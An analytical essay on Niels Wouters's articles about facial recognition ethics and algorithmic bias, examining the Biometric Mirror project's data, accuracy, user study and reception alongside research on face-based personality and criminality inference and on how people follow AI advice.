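# Niels Wouters's public writing on facial recognition ethics and algorithmic bias

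## What Wouters wrote, and what he means by facial recognition

Niels Wouters is a designer and researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how computers affect them. He led the project behind Biometric Mirror, a 2018 demonstration system that photographed a person's face and displayed 14 attributes, from age to "weirdness", that a computer model had inferred from the picture. Its makers knew the inferences were unreliable and built it so that people would argue about whether anyone should act on such inferences. Between 2018 and 2021 Wouters also wrote a few short articles for general readers about this kind of technology and about algorithmic bias, the tendency of a computer system to treat some groups of people worse than others. He wrote most of them with a co-author, and they appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the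 public, and in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's online magazine.

Wouters trained as an architect. He has a doctorate in architectural engineering and degrees in architectural design, computer science and human-computer interaction, according to a speaker's biography, Transitions Film Festival's *Speaking @ More Human Than Human*. His early research was about screens in public places. The Belgian index researchportal.be lists papers from 2015 and 2016, several of them with Andrew Vande Moere, on whether public displays should be interactive and on the tension between taking part in an installation and performing for onlookers. He then became a research fellow at the University of Melbourne. By February 2020 he was also head of research and emerging practice at Science Gallery Melbourne, according to Australian Science Communicators' *Niels Wouters*. In 2021 he was a senior design researcher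 at the consultancy Paper Giant. MPavilion's *Niels Wouters*, a biography from that year, describes him as an advocate of making technology ethics "participatory and inclusive". His public record on the subject appears to end with a panel discussion in December 2021.

### What users of Biometric Mirror saw

Wouters, Kelly and colleagues (2019) describe the encounter screen by screen in *Biometric Mirror*, the academic paper on the project. The display stood in a public space beside a library on the Melbourne campus. Passers-by saw themselves on it in black and white, next to the question of whether they wanted to see what computers knew about them, and could raise a hand to say yes. The next screen was plain white and blue, styled like a programmer's text interface, with live video of the user's face on the left and text on the right. The text included a note on the growing popularity of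 facial analysis and a request to step closer and consent to a photograph. The system took a single picture. It showed age and gender three seconds apart, then paused for consent again before listing 12 more attributes, each with a value and the model's confidence in it: race, emotion, kindness, happiness, commonness, responsibility, attractiveness, sociability, introversion, aggressiveness, weirdness and emotional stability. Finally, the display presented an imagined consequence, which the software chose from 12 prepared scenarios according to the psychological attribute with the highest confidence. A user with a high score for aggressiveness had to imagine the data going to the police, who would monitor every movement. In the scenario for introversion, recruitment agencies ruled the user out of all management positions, and in the one for weirdness, health professionals urged counselling.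 Users could end the session at any point by covering their eyes or walking away, and the display then showed a closing screen, followed by instructions for removing their data.

In nearly all his articles, Wouters reuses one part of the design by asking readers to imagine an insurer, a landlord or an official acting on a computer's mistake about them.

### The articles

The first article came out in July 2018, in two nearly identical versions. Pursuit (2018) published it on 23 July as "Holding a black mirror up to artificial intelligence", and The Conversation ran it under a longer title about what happens if an AI that assesses people's character "gets it wrong". A Science Gallery reading list compiled by Balaniuk credits both versions to Wouters and Frank Vetere, a colleague in the university's School of Computing and Information Systems. They begin with the film *Minority Report*, in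 which police arrest people for murders that have not yet happened, then ask how anyone could appeal against an algorithm's decision without access to the data or the reasoning behind it.

Publishing this article was part of the study's plan for limiting harm. The team had trained the model on other people's opinions of faces, and its predictions were close to random, so users were likely to receive false and unflattering verdicts. Wouters and colleagues saw a risk that these verdicts could harm users, especially those whom other people already misjudge, and that the public might think the researchers endorsed them. During a two-week trial among research staff, two researchers raised ethical concerns, which the team attributed to the lack of any public explanation of the study's aims. The team therefore wrote the article for two outlets, to appear on launch day. It also put contact details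 for the university's counselling service next to the display, and university staff had statements ready in case of criticism. Pursuit published its version the day before the public opening on 24 July.

The University of Melbourne's own publicity shows why an explanation was necessary. Its launch statement, *Biometric Mirror highlights flaws in artificial intelligence*, opens by announcing a system that can "detect and display people's personality traits" from a photograph. Wouters explains only near the end that the system estimates how the public would perceive a face, and that it would be inappropriate to draw conclusions about anyone's psychology from it. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have believed that the system could detect personality, which is the belief the project was meant to challenge.

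Wouters and colleagues think the plan worked. They credit the articles with setting the right tone, and the university never had to issue its prepared statements. Some overseas outlets, however, left out the ethical purpose and reported only that the team could read personality from a photograph. It is hard to know how much of the calm reception was due to the articles, because there was no launch without them to compare. Wouters and Vetere wrote the 2018 articles before any member of the public had used the display, so the articles set out a concern and a purpose but contain no findings.

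The next article appeared nearly two years later. Wouters and Kelly (2020), in *The danger of surveillance tech post COVID-19*, published in Pursuit on 24 May, warn that surveillance tools governments adopt to fight the pandemic may outlast it. Ryan Kelly had also co-authored the Biometric Mirror study. He and Wouters write that thousands of people had tried the application, and report finding no widespread public understanding of how the technology works or how people can misuse it.

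*What if Melbourne was a giant Dungeons and Dragons game?* (Rogerson and Wouters, 2021), also published in Pursuit, on 18 May 2021, is lighter in tone. Melissa Rogerson, the first author, and Wouters present Biometric DnD, an application that turned a photograph of a player's face into a character for the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Experienced players helped translate personality traits into the game's attributes, such as charisma and wisdom, and the application generated more than 25,000 characters in just under a week. Rogerson and Wouters then explain that the system was biased because it treated glasses as a sign of intelligence and beards as a sign of aggression. They ask readers how they would feel if a similar score decided whether they could rent a home.

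The last article, "TikTok captures your face", appeared in Pursuit (2021) on 26 July. It is about a change in TikTok's privacy policy that allowed the platform to collect "faceprints and voiceprints", digital records of a face or voice that can identify a person, from users in the United States. Wouters probably wrote or co-wrote it, but his authorship is less certain than for the other articles. His author page, Pursuit's *Dr Niels Wouters*, lists it, but also lists "Should we work with or turn off AI?" from July 2019, which Paterson (2019) wrote alone. That article mentions Wouters only as the developer of Biometric Mirror and a participant in a discussion at a music festival. The magazine's topic index, Pursuit's *Privacy*, attributes the TikTok warning to "University of Melbourne experts", so he probably had at least one co-author.

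### Two technologies under one name

Face recognition means deciding whether two images show the same person. A phone does this when it compares a face with its owner's stored record before unlocking. Other systems compare a face with a whole list. The British company Facewatch scans faces at shop entrances and compares them with those of known offenders, and a person reviews the result before an alert goes out, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch appoints leading privacy barrister as UK retail facial recognition expands* (May 2026). Facial analysis means inferring attributes such as age, gender, emotion or personality from a face. An advertising screen does this when it guesses a viewer's age and picks an advertisement to match, without needing to know who the viewer is. Biometric Mirror also does facial analysis.

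Wouters often calls both technologies "facial recognition". The 2018 articles do not use the phrase, although Wouters and Vetere mention police use of driver's licence photographs alongside shopping centres that analyse faces for advertising. In the academic paper, Wouters and colleagues mostly write "facial analysis", which is accurate. The wording changes in 2020, when Wouters and Kelly define facial recognition technologies as systems that scan for faces and "either attempt to classify them or make assessments of their character". Taken literally, this definition excludes face recognition, yet their next example is a set of tools said to identify people wearing masks, which is face recognition. The TikTok article also mixes the two. The new faceprints could identify people, while the lawsuit it mentions accused the company of using "facial recognition" to work out users' age, gender and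 ethnicity. TikTok rejected that allegation and settled for US$92 million.

In *Are you a wizard or a fighter?*, its publicity for Biometric DnD, the University of Melbourne also wrote that "facial recognition technology" produced the characters' scores.

At an online panel hosted by the University of Technology Sydney in December 2021, Wouters introduced Biometric Mirror as "our own controversial facial recognition system" and tried it on himself (transcript, UTS, *Recording*). It rated his aggressiveness as average and prompted him to imagine the police using the information to monitor his movements. Another panelist, Duncan Anderson, an executive director at the New South Wales Police Force, called the demonstration interesting and concerning, but objected that "face recognition" should be separated from what he called "face classification". He said that, as he understood it, judging a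 person's gender or ethnicity works quite differently from determining whether two or more photographs show the same person.

Anderson had a stake in making that distinction, because his force matches images from crime scenes against photographs of people it has charged, and the audience had just watched a demonstration that ended with imaginary police misuse. But the distinction is sound, and Wouters did not dispute it. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and someone can usually find out which, whereas a "weirdness" rating has no right answer to check it against. So however poor Biometric Mirror's ratings of its users were, they are not evidence of how often a police search identifies the wrong person.

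Some of Wouters's arguments also apply to matching, and the one about mistakes may apply even better there. When the panel's chair, the former Human Rights Commissioner Edward Santow, asked him for good uses of the technology, Wouters brought up false positives and false negatives in criminal cases. In matching, a false positive links a face to the wrong person and a false negative misses the right one. Biometric Update's *Biometrics demand holds firm across core and emerging use cases*, from April 2026, reports a legal challenge in London brought in part by a community volunteer whom police had wrongfully detained after a live match. Even a low error rate matters when a system produces many alerts. Facewatch says its system produced more than 500,000 in 2025, and if one in a hundred were wrong (a made-up rate, for illustration), over 5,000 would be false. But the High Court ruled that the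 Metropolitan Police had not breached human rights law, so errors alone do not establish that the practice is unlawful.

His worry about opaque decisions applies less fully to face matching. Someone wrongly matched may not know how the system reached its answer, but they can still show that they were somewhere else, and another person can compare the two photographs. Anderson told the panel that trained examiners in New South Wales review each match and that investigators use the result only as a lead. Wouters had praised much the same arrangement in medicine, where a professional makes the decision based on the machine's suggestion. But someone who scores low for "responsibility" can't disprove the score with an alibi, and a human reviewer has nothing to check it against.

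The objection to surveillance applies more strongly to matching than to analysis. A screen that estimates ages need not track anyone, but a system that recognises the same face on many cameras can reconstruct where a person has been. Wouters and Kelly describe authorities doing something close to this during the pandemic, when they used camera footage to retrace the movements of patients with a fever. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, because a more accurate system would track people more effectively.

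The argument from physiognomy does not apply to identity checks. Physiognomy is the discredited practice of reading character from facial features, which Wouters and Kelly trace from the eighteenth century to recent attempts to spot criminals by their faces. During his demonstration, Wouters remarked that many of the traits on the screen "have nothing to do with my face". That is a serious objection to a machine that rates aggressiveness, but not to one that checks a passport photograph, because a person's appearance does bear on whether the photograph is theirs.

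## How human ratings of photographs become a computer's judgment

Biometric Mirror's judgments are based on strangers' opinions of photographs. The photographs came from the *10k US Adult Faces Database*, which Wilma Bainbridge, Phillip Isola and Aude Oliva described in a 2013 paper on why people remember some faces better than others. The database contains 10,168 photographs and, for 2,222 of them, people's ratings of how attractive, aggressive or emotionally unstable the person seemed. It has no measure of what the people in the photographs were actually like.

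Wouters and colleagues report that 1,274 raters each judged an average of 26.24 photographs. That makes about 33,430 assessments, or 15 for each photograph. A 2018 column in The Washington Times mistakenly gave 33,430 as the number of raters, 26 times the actual number. The standard deviation of the number of photographs per rater was 68, far above the average, so a minority of raters must have judged many more faces than the rest, and their tastes shaped many of the labels. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues later collected about 1.3 million judgments of 1,004 computer-generated faces on 34 attributes, or roughly 38 for each attribute of each face.

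For some attributes, the raters' scale from 1 to 10 left too few photographs at each score, so the team reduced it to low, average and high. This made training easier but lost information. A face that half the raters scored 2 and the other half 9 could get the same label as a face that everybody scored 5 or 6, and the model would be trained without any record that people disagreed about the first one.

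Wouters and colleagues then trained the model with two Microsoft products: Azure Face, a ready-made service for analysing faces, and Custom Vision, which builds a classifier from a customer's labelled pictures. During training, the software adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. It then applies those settings to new photographs. No programmer defined aggressiveness, so when the display showed a user in Melbourne a high aggressiveness rating, the rating meant that their photograph resembled pictures of Americans whom raters had thought aggressive.

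### Prejudiced labels and missing faces

In their 2020 article, Wouters and Kelly warn that false positives are more likely when datasets are too small or "haphazardly developed". Biometric Mirror illustrates the first problem. Its makers report the racial make-up of its 2,222 rated photographs in percentages, which correspond exactly to 1,837 Caucasian, 221 African, 72 Hispanic, 68 Asian and 24 Middle Eastern faces. A program that always answered "Caucasian" would be right for about 83% of these photographs but wrong for every other face. The psychological attributes have the same problem. Each has three levels, so the 24 Middle Eastern faces average eight per level. If several of those eight are squinting, the model may associate squinting with the label. Biometric Mirror misjudged users' race fairly often, which Wouters and colleagues attributed to the large majority of Caucasian faces.

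Prejudice in the labels is a separate fault that more photographs would not fix. If raters think that dark-skinned men look aggressive, ten times as many pictures of dark-skinned men will only train the model to reproduce that opinion more reliably. And even with perfectly fair raters, the model would still have been unreliable on Middle Eastern faces, because it was trained on so few. People who say that an algorithm needs "better data" often mean a more balanced sample, which addresses only the shortage of some faces.

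The team left both in place on purpose. They kept the database's labels, including a gender label with only two values, so that users would experience the harm such labels do. Biometric Mirror is therefore a fair illustration of how bias gets into a model, but it doesn't reliably show how much bias a commercial product contains, because a company that wanted to reduce bias would at least try to fix the sample.

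### What the accuracy figures measure

To test the model, the team used k-fold cross-validation. They divided the photographs into several parts, trained the model on all but one, tested it on the part left out, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Precision was 58.7% and recall 53.3%. If those averages held for the label "high aggressiveness", about 59 of every 100 photographs the model gave that label would really carry it, and the model would find about 53 of every 100 photographs that did carry it.

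Wouters and colleagues describe most of the predictions as "close to random". That would be fair for a choice between two equally common answers, where guessing is right half the time, but the psychological attributes had three levels. If these were equally common, guessing would be right a third of the time, and the model did clearly better than that. If most faces were rated "average" on most attributes, which seems likely when people score strangers, a program could seem fairly accurate by always answering "average". The model certainly reproduced the raters' opinions poorly, but it is hard to say how much it had learned, because the paper gives one pair of figures for the whole model and no baseline.

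Even a perfect score would have shown only that the model's ratings matched the raters'. If the raters thought a careful accountant looked irresponsible, "low responsibility" would count as the correct answer.

Newer systems come much closer to human impressions without being trained on a special set of ratings. In *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025) asked three general-purpose models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to rate 120 faces on 13 traits, with the same instructions that human participants received in an earlier worldwide study. When people rate faces, most of the variation follows two dimensions, roughly how trustworthy and how dominant a person looks. Gürkan and colleagues looked for the same dimensions in the models' ratings with principal component analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together.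 In the original human research, trustworthiness had a loading of 0.94 on the first dimension, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In the models it was between 0.81 and 0.87. Dominance had a loading of 0.92 on the second dimension in people and 0.85 to 0.87 in the models. Across 11 world regions, the models' first dimension matched people's almost exactly, but the second fell short of the researchers' threshold for similarity in every region.

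These were 2024 models, and later ones may differ. But the study shows how closely models can match human impressions without anyone learning whether any of the 120 people were trustworthy.

### Beards, glasses and Dungeons & Dragons

Biometric DnD, a 2021 game application, shows how a system can build further decisions on an impression. Wouters, Rogerson and Hu (2021), in *The Potential for Facial Biometrics in Role-Playing Games*, present it as a successor to Biometric Mirror. A model first rated the player's photograph for traits such as aggressiveness and weirdness. Rules that the team had developed with experienced players then converted these ratings into six game attributes, each scored from 3 to 18, and an "alignment", the character's moral outlook, which ranges from lawful good to chaotic evil. The highest attributes determined whether the character was, for example, a wizard or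 a barbarian. Any mistake in the first ratings carried through every later step and was not visible on the finished character sheet.

Rogerson and Wouters report that the application gave more than a quarter of players the traits of a chaotic evil barbarian. An even spread across the nine alignments would have put about 11% of players in each, and fewer in each combination of alignment and class. The model or the conversion rules may have favoured that result, or the people who tried the application may have had similar faces, so the figure is little evidence of the morals of people in Melbourne.

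The model had rated the barbarians as aggressive, fairly weird and not particularly kind. When Rogerson and Wouters looked at the photographs, they noticed that these players tended to be fairly young and to have beards, while the wizards, rated as intelligent, tended to have nice smiles and glasses. Their conclusion that beards and glasses affected the scores may well be right, but they drew it without a controlled test. Nearly everyone with a beard is a man, so if the original raters found men more aggressive-looking than women, bearded players would get high aggression scores even if the beard itself made no difference.

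A controlled test would change only the beard. Wouters came close to this with his own face in 2018, when he told The Washington Times that he was rated ten years older and more aggressive at the end of a week without shaving than on a Monday morning. Jonathan Jarry describes a similar test of a commercial face-reading app in *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, published by the McGill Office for Science and Society. The app classified him as a bear when his expression was neutral and as a horse when he smiled, in the same clothes and the same light. Because a person's character doesn't change between two photographs, these results count against any claim that such systems detect a lasting trait, though they are single cases.

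For *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 realistic faces and made about 50 edited versions of each, changing one feature at a time, including eyewear, facial hair, tattoos and clothing. For each picture, six openly available AI models then chose between pairs of descriptions, such as "responsible" or "irresponsible", in 25 kinds of judgment. About 15 visual features accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift in the answers. Clothing style had the largest effect and hair colour almost none. But the clothing edits required a full-body picture, so some of their effect may come from the wider view.

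Kolli and colleagues also compared the unedited faces by group. For each judgment, they calculated the average chance that a model would choose the favourable description for each group. The standard deviation of those averages was 7.5 percentage points across age groups, 6.9 across body types, 3.8 across ethnic groups and 3.0 between men and women. The models tended to judge old and obese people less favourably. Personality judgments changed less than judgments of wealth or style, so the study only partly supports the idea that one accessory can transform a person's apparent character. Consistent with Rogerson and Wouters, *VIGNETTE* (2025), another study of models that interpret pictures, found that the models associated glasses with competence. The models also rated people with darker skin lower for sociability, competence and status.

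### Physiognomy and the criminal face

Wouters and Kelly see such systems as a return to physiognomy. Their history of it begins with Johann Kaspar Lavater, a Swiss minister who popularised the reading of portraits in the late eighteenth century. It continues with Francis Galton, an English scientist and champion of eugenics who set out in the nineteenth century to measure facial features as signs of psychology, and Cesare Lombroso, an Italian criminologist who wanted the law to provide for screening and isolating people with supposed defects. Wouters and Kelly add that such ideas later influenced Nazi Germany. Jarry traces physiognomy back to ancient Mesopotamia, but Lavater's books brought it a mass audience. Jarry quotes a 1902 handbook that still taught that a drooping nose was evidence of deceit.

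A bad history does not prove a modern claim false, so it matters whether the new studies are any better. Wouters and Kelly mention two in which researchers claimed to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Wu and Zhang reported an accuracy of almost 90% in 2016, and Hashemi and Hall reported 97% in 2020.

In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020), Bowyer, King and colleagues explain why these figures are probably worthless. Hashemi and Hall took all their "criminal" pictures from one collection of police mugshots and all the others from five unrelated collections. The mugshots were scans of printed photographs, made with a single camera model, while the other pictures were taken of live people with various cameras. Even the file formats differed. A neural network will exploit any consistent difference between two groups of pictures, so it could reach 97% by recognising which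 pictures were scans. Wu and Zhang's data had a similar problem, because the criminals' photographs came from police sources and the rest from the internet. The labels were also doubtful, because a person in a mugshot has been arrested but may not be guilty.

Bowyer and colleagues also ask readers to imagine five photographs of one man: before he thinks of a crime, after he decides on one, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. Anyone who trains a criminality detector has to decide which of these show a criminal face. Either he was born with one, as Lombroso believed, or his face changed at some point, and neither is plausible. This objection would hold even if all the photographs came from the same camera.

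Wouters and Kelly describe the 2016 paper as "now-withdrawn", which appears to be a mistake. Wu and Zhang left the research online and, after the paper set off a wide public discussion, answered their critics in an addendum, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016). They complained that critics had misrepresented their motives, but conceded that a positive result would mean little in practice. Criminals are a small minority, so even a low rate of false alarms among everyone else produces far more innocent suspects than guilty ones. They calculated that a classifier that caught 89% of criminals would be right about only 4.39% of the people it flagged.

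Hashemi and Hall retracted their 2020 paper after Wouters and Kelly had written about it. According to the retraction notice in the *Journal of Big Data*, the reason was that Hashemi and Hall had not sought approval from their ethics committee, not a problem with cameras or file formats. So neither paper's formal status settles the scientific question. The case against both papers rests on Bowyer and colleagues' argument, which is strong.

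### Whether faces predict anything about character

Research that uses people's own answers to personality questionnaires as labels is a harder test for Wouters. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) analysed photographs of 96,909 graduates of American business schools, most of them men. It used an updated version of a model that other researchers had trained on volunteers' photographs and questionnaires to estimate the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the original validation, the model's estimates correlated weakly but positively with people's own answers, from 0.14 to 0.36 depending on the trait.

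The estimates also predicted careers. Guenzel and colleagues ranked graduates by how favourable their estimated personality was for pay. In their first job after graduating, men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth, and women in the top fifth earned 11.8% more than women in the bottom fifth. After the researchers allowed for race, attractiveness, age, school and features of the photograph such as smiling and glasses, the gaps shrank to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. For men, that is still more than the 3.5% gap between Black and White graduates in the same data. In a 2026 version of the study, they add that people tend to enter occupations where their estimated traits are valued.

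These results make it hard to deny that a photograph contains some information about the person in it, but it is less clear what kind. The pay figures are estimates that a data company calculated from each person's employer, position, industry, location and seniority, so the study is really about who gets which kind of job. The volunteers also chose their own pictures. A conscientious person may submit a tidier photograph, in which case the model has learned about grooming rather than facial structure. Guenzel and colleagues suggest that genes and hormones may affect both face and personality, but they also mention that other people's reactions to a face can shape how its owner behaves. They leave the question of mechanism to other researchers. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026), which trains a model to assign personality types from faces, states that the patterns it found reflect how the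 model organises visual cues and imply no causal link between appearance and character.

Even if the correlations are real and stable, they are a bad basis for judging an individual. The highest of the five, 0.36, accounts for about 13% of the variation between people, and one of 0.14 accounts for about 2%. An employer might reject every applicant whose photograph puts them in the lower half for the best-predicted trait. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 38 of every 100 remaining applicants would actually belong in the lower half, and 38 of every 100 rejected applicants would belong in the upper half. For the worst-predicted trait the figure would be about 46, and tossing a coin would give 50.

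The employer might still benefit slightly over thousands of applicants, which is why a weak signal can be commercially attractive. A recruiter could point out that other signals are weak too. Guenzel and colleagues note that co-workers' assessments of someone's personality correlate at only 0.30 to 0.41 with the person's own. But co-workers have seen the person at work, and an employer can ask them for an example. If faces predict careers partly because people have always treated some faces better than others, an employer who selects by face would be rewarding applicants for past favourable treatment.

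## What people believed when a computer judged their faces

The harm an unreliable reading does depends partly on whether people believe it. Wouters and colleagues studied this in the space beside the Melbourne library, where Biometric Mirror ran for 50 consecutive days in 2018. Users completed the whole sequence in 653 (82%) of the 798 logged interactions. Of the 145 that ended early, 77 stopped at age, the first attribute on the screen, and 13 at attractiveness. A third of users came alone, a third in pairs and the rest in larger groups, so most people saw their results with others present.

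During the first 21 days, three researchers spent a total of 51 hours watching the display. They interviewed 40 people who had just used it, 17 women and 23 men, for about six minutes each. They asked how accurate the analysis seemed, what people thought of its ethics, and which other uses of facial analysis they had heard of. The researchers then reviewed the notes and recordings together to agree on an interpretation. Their paper uses words like "most" and "several" instead of counts, so it is a better guide to the kinds of beliefs people held than to how common they were.

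### What users already knew

When the researchers asked where such technology was in use, a large majority could think only of security: watching crowds, police work and forensic investigations. Most were comfortable with this because they thought it made the public safer. One interviewee (P01) supposed it was mostly about "being able to find people". Interviewees began to worry about profiling only at the end, when the researchers told them that shops and recruiters used similar technology and that it was increasingly used to govern society in Chinese cities.

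Finding people is a use of face recognition, while the uses in shops and recruitment are mostly facial analysis. So most interviewees had heard of face recognition but knew little about facial analysis, although they had just used it. Their worry about profiling is weaker evidence than their lack of awareness, because they expressed it after a prompt that was hardly neutral.

### Doubters and believers

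Most interviewees did not believe what the display told them about their personality. One man (P19) with a low score for responsibility pointed out that he had been a carer for his disabled brother. Others lost trust in the system when it got their race wrong. Users also compared the system to horoscopes and to phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

The carer sensibly checked the reading against his own life, but a user who got a flatteringly high score for responsibility would have had no reason to object after the same check, even though that score was just as poorly founded. P26 questioned more generally whether personality and appearance correlate reliably, and thought that if they did not, using such a system would only encourage prejudice.

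An experiment by Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, suggests that people's doubts about a prediction depend a good deal on whether they like it. They gave 238 people invented predictions about their investing behaviour, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test. Half got good news and half got bad. Those with bad news rated the predictions 1.19 points less valid on a seven-point scale, whatever the source. Positive AI predictions had a baseline rating of 5.1, so bad news would lower that to just below the midpoint. Biometric Mirror's verdicts were often harsh, and some of its users' scepticism may have been reluctance to accept an insult. Lee and colleagues also found that people who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI's as well.

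Several interviewees in Melbourne believed the readings. P03 said the result must be right because "computers are better than people at drawing such conclusions". P07, whom the display had apparently called introverted, first admitted to being an introvert "in some parts", then denied it, then decided that it depended. Wouters and colleagues take this as a sign that the system made some people question how they understood themselves. That may be true, but most people are introverted in some situations and not in others, so P07 could have given much the same answer to a friend.

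Other researchers have seen similar deference. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about recent emotional events while an on-screen meter supposedly tracked the mood of their writing. The meter moved at random, yet the median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7. One user excused it with "I did not give it enough to work with". Twelve people are far too few to show how common this is, and four of them were mainly helping to improve the design. But the paper also describes an earlier program, KnowMe, that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Its users hesitated to correct its descriptions even when they disagreed.

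It can be reasonable to change your mind because of a computer's assessment. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) had 20 people at one organisation compare their ratings of their own communication style with ratings that an AI model had inferred from their workplace communications, and some revised their own ratings. Unlike P07, who saw only a word on a screen and a confidence value, these participants could judge whether the evidence was any good, because the AI's ratings came with excerpts from conversations they had taken part in.

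### From 40 interviews to the public

In 2020, Wouters and Kelly claimed that the public does not widely understand facial recognition. They based this on users at schools, galleries, the World Economic Forum and the World Bank, but gave no figures for what those users knew. The 40 interviews cannot establish the claim for the public at large, because everyone interviewed had been on one campus and had chosen to try the display. But the interviews do make it plausible, because students and academic staff are probably better informed about technology than most people. If they had not heard of facial analysis in recruitment, most other people probably had not either.

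The evidence for overtrust, or believing a computer's judgment more than its accuracy warrants, is weaker. Wouters and colleagues conclude that there is "a common misunderstanding" about the objectiveness and validity of these algorithms, but they also write that most participants put no faith in the psychological analysis and only several did. The study is therefore better evidence of poor understanding than of general overtrust. Many of the doubters also seem to have misunderstood the system, because they rejected their own result rather than the method, but that is a different problem from trusting computers too much.

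Some of the doubt may also have come from the project's own publicity. The launch articles drew visitors from outside the university. The paper gives P11 as an example of these visitors and also lists P11 among three interviewees who called the system's logic flawed. P11 may have arrived with a warning already in mind. The team did not measure anyone's attitudes beforehand and had no comparison group, such as people who read a leaflet instead. Wouters and colleagues may be right that the display made people reflect on surveillance, but they can't show how much of that reflection was new or whether a machine had to insult people to prompt it.

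### Whether it was right to provoke people

The team deliberately gave people readings it expected to be wrong, but took steps to protect them. Besides providing counselling details and repeatedly asking for consent, it put a web address on every screen. The web page explained each attribute and listed people to contact. The team also changed the database's "emotional instability" to "emotional stability", and began each scenario with "imagine that" so nobody would think the decision was real. The university's ethics committee approved the study.

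No user complained through any channel the team had advertised. The researchers saw people laugh at their own and their friends' results, and photograph the results to compare them. P31 described the display as a computer that had "gone rogue" and was insulting people as if it were having a bad day.

This is only partly reassuring. The space was open 13 hours a day, and the researchers were there for at most 8% of that time and did not systematically follow up with users. Someone hurt by a low score for attractiveness might well have laughed along with friends and gone home. Wouters and colleagues themselves worry that a user might struggle with the analysis later, or come under pressure from friends or strangers who saw it. They also saw a bystander end someone else's session by putting her hand in front of the user's face, and realised that a bystander could just as easily have raised a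 hand to consent for the user.

The researchers who built Biometric Mirror believe that the risk was no greater than with existing systems. That is a weak defence, because they built it in response to the harm those systems do. Also, an advertising screen that classifies a passer-by doesn't announce the result to the people next to them. A better defence is that users could leave at any time and that no police officer or employer received the results.

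Another difficulty is that some people may have stayed away. The team had expected comments on the display's binary gender label but received none. Wouters and colleagues suspect that the display looked so much like a real surveillance system that it put off the people such systems most often harm. They also thought this resemblance made the display provocative, so they could not easily have removed it. If they are right, the lack of complaints mostly reflects the views of people with less to fear, and so does the interviewees' comfort with police uses, which people the police often stop might not share.

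### Reporters and recruiters

During the 50 days, online outlets in 20 countries published 155 news articles about the project, and people posted 2,588 messages about it on social media. A media metrics company estimated the readership at almost 204 million. By 2020 the estimate had grown to 300 million people, according to the University of Melbourne's *Biometric Mirror's new technology temple in the Netherlands*. It says this reach gave "massive numbers of individuals" the chance to experience the demonstrator, but most of them can only have read about it or had the chance to read about it.

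Most coverage explained the display's purpose. The World Economic Forum's *This AI judges you based on the biases we've instilled it with* (2018) quotes Wouters on "how easy it is to implement AI that discriminates". Digital Trends' *Judgmental A.I. mirror rates how trustworthy you are based on your looks* warns that the display might label an Asian student Hispanic or an Indigenous Australian African. One Twitter user wrote a thread of 25 imaginary scenarios in which covering one's eyes had become the standard way to refuse surveillance. In one, researchers cause outrage by claiming that the way people make the gesture reveals their sexuality.

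A foreign supplier of face recognition technology asked to include Biometric Mirror in its products. Three recruitment companies, two of them local, wanted to discuss working with the team, and one of the local firms said by email that it hoped to add the personality analysis to its existing recruitment process. The team did not go ahead, because the model was unreliable.

The four enquiries show that some firms were interested in such a tool without evidence that it worked, but not that recruiters will buy anything. Wouters and colleagues think some of the confusion came from overseas stories that left out the project's ethical purpose. A company that had read only those stories had a good reason to write to the team, and might have lost interest on seeing the accuracy figures. A recruiter might also want to know how a candidate's face will strike a client, and a model of strangers' impressions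 is roughly the right product for that, however unfair its use would be. Alexander Todorov, who studies first impressions, told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that inferring stable personality traits from faces is "deeply problematic" but that the technology is already very accessible and will become more so.

The enquiries also make the interviewees' scepticism less comforting. P19 could dismiss his score for responsibility because he had seen it and knew about his brother. In a real application, the recruiter would decide whether to believe the score, and the applicant might never see it.

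### When people follow a computer's advice

An influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" reported that people forgive a computer's mistakes less readily than a person's, while a 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation" reported that people preferred a computer's advice. Jackson Lu and colleagues tried to reconcile the two by combining 163 studies, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). They found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not require attention to the individual. Judging someone's character does require it, which fits the doubts of most users in Melbourne. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis covering 76,142 participants, found that consumers' average aversion was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

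MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of résumé screening, which a recruiter may see as an impersonal task that AI does better, while applicants see it as very personal.

People's opinions of a computer's advice are also a poor guide to how they use it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, with résumés of similar quality. Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants showed no significant preference by race. When the simulated AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, about 90% of choices favoured them, and when it recommended only the Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates, about 90% favoured those candidates. Participants who rated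 the recommendations as poor were still influenced. When the AI recommended against white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour them than with no advice.

The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants who used the recommendation to break a tie were not ignoring better evidence. Most participants also had little hiring experience. Wilson's co-author Aylin Caliskan says in a University of Washington statement (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to get. The recruiters in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) decide for each job whether to look at the AI's recommendations, whereas Wilson's participants had them on the screen. Even so, the experiment is a warning against relying on research interviews to predict behavior. P39, who worked in welfare, told the Melbourne researchers that computers leave no room for the subtleties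 of talking to someone, but we can't know from that what P39 would do with a score on the screen and a queue of clients.

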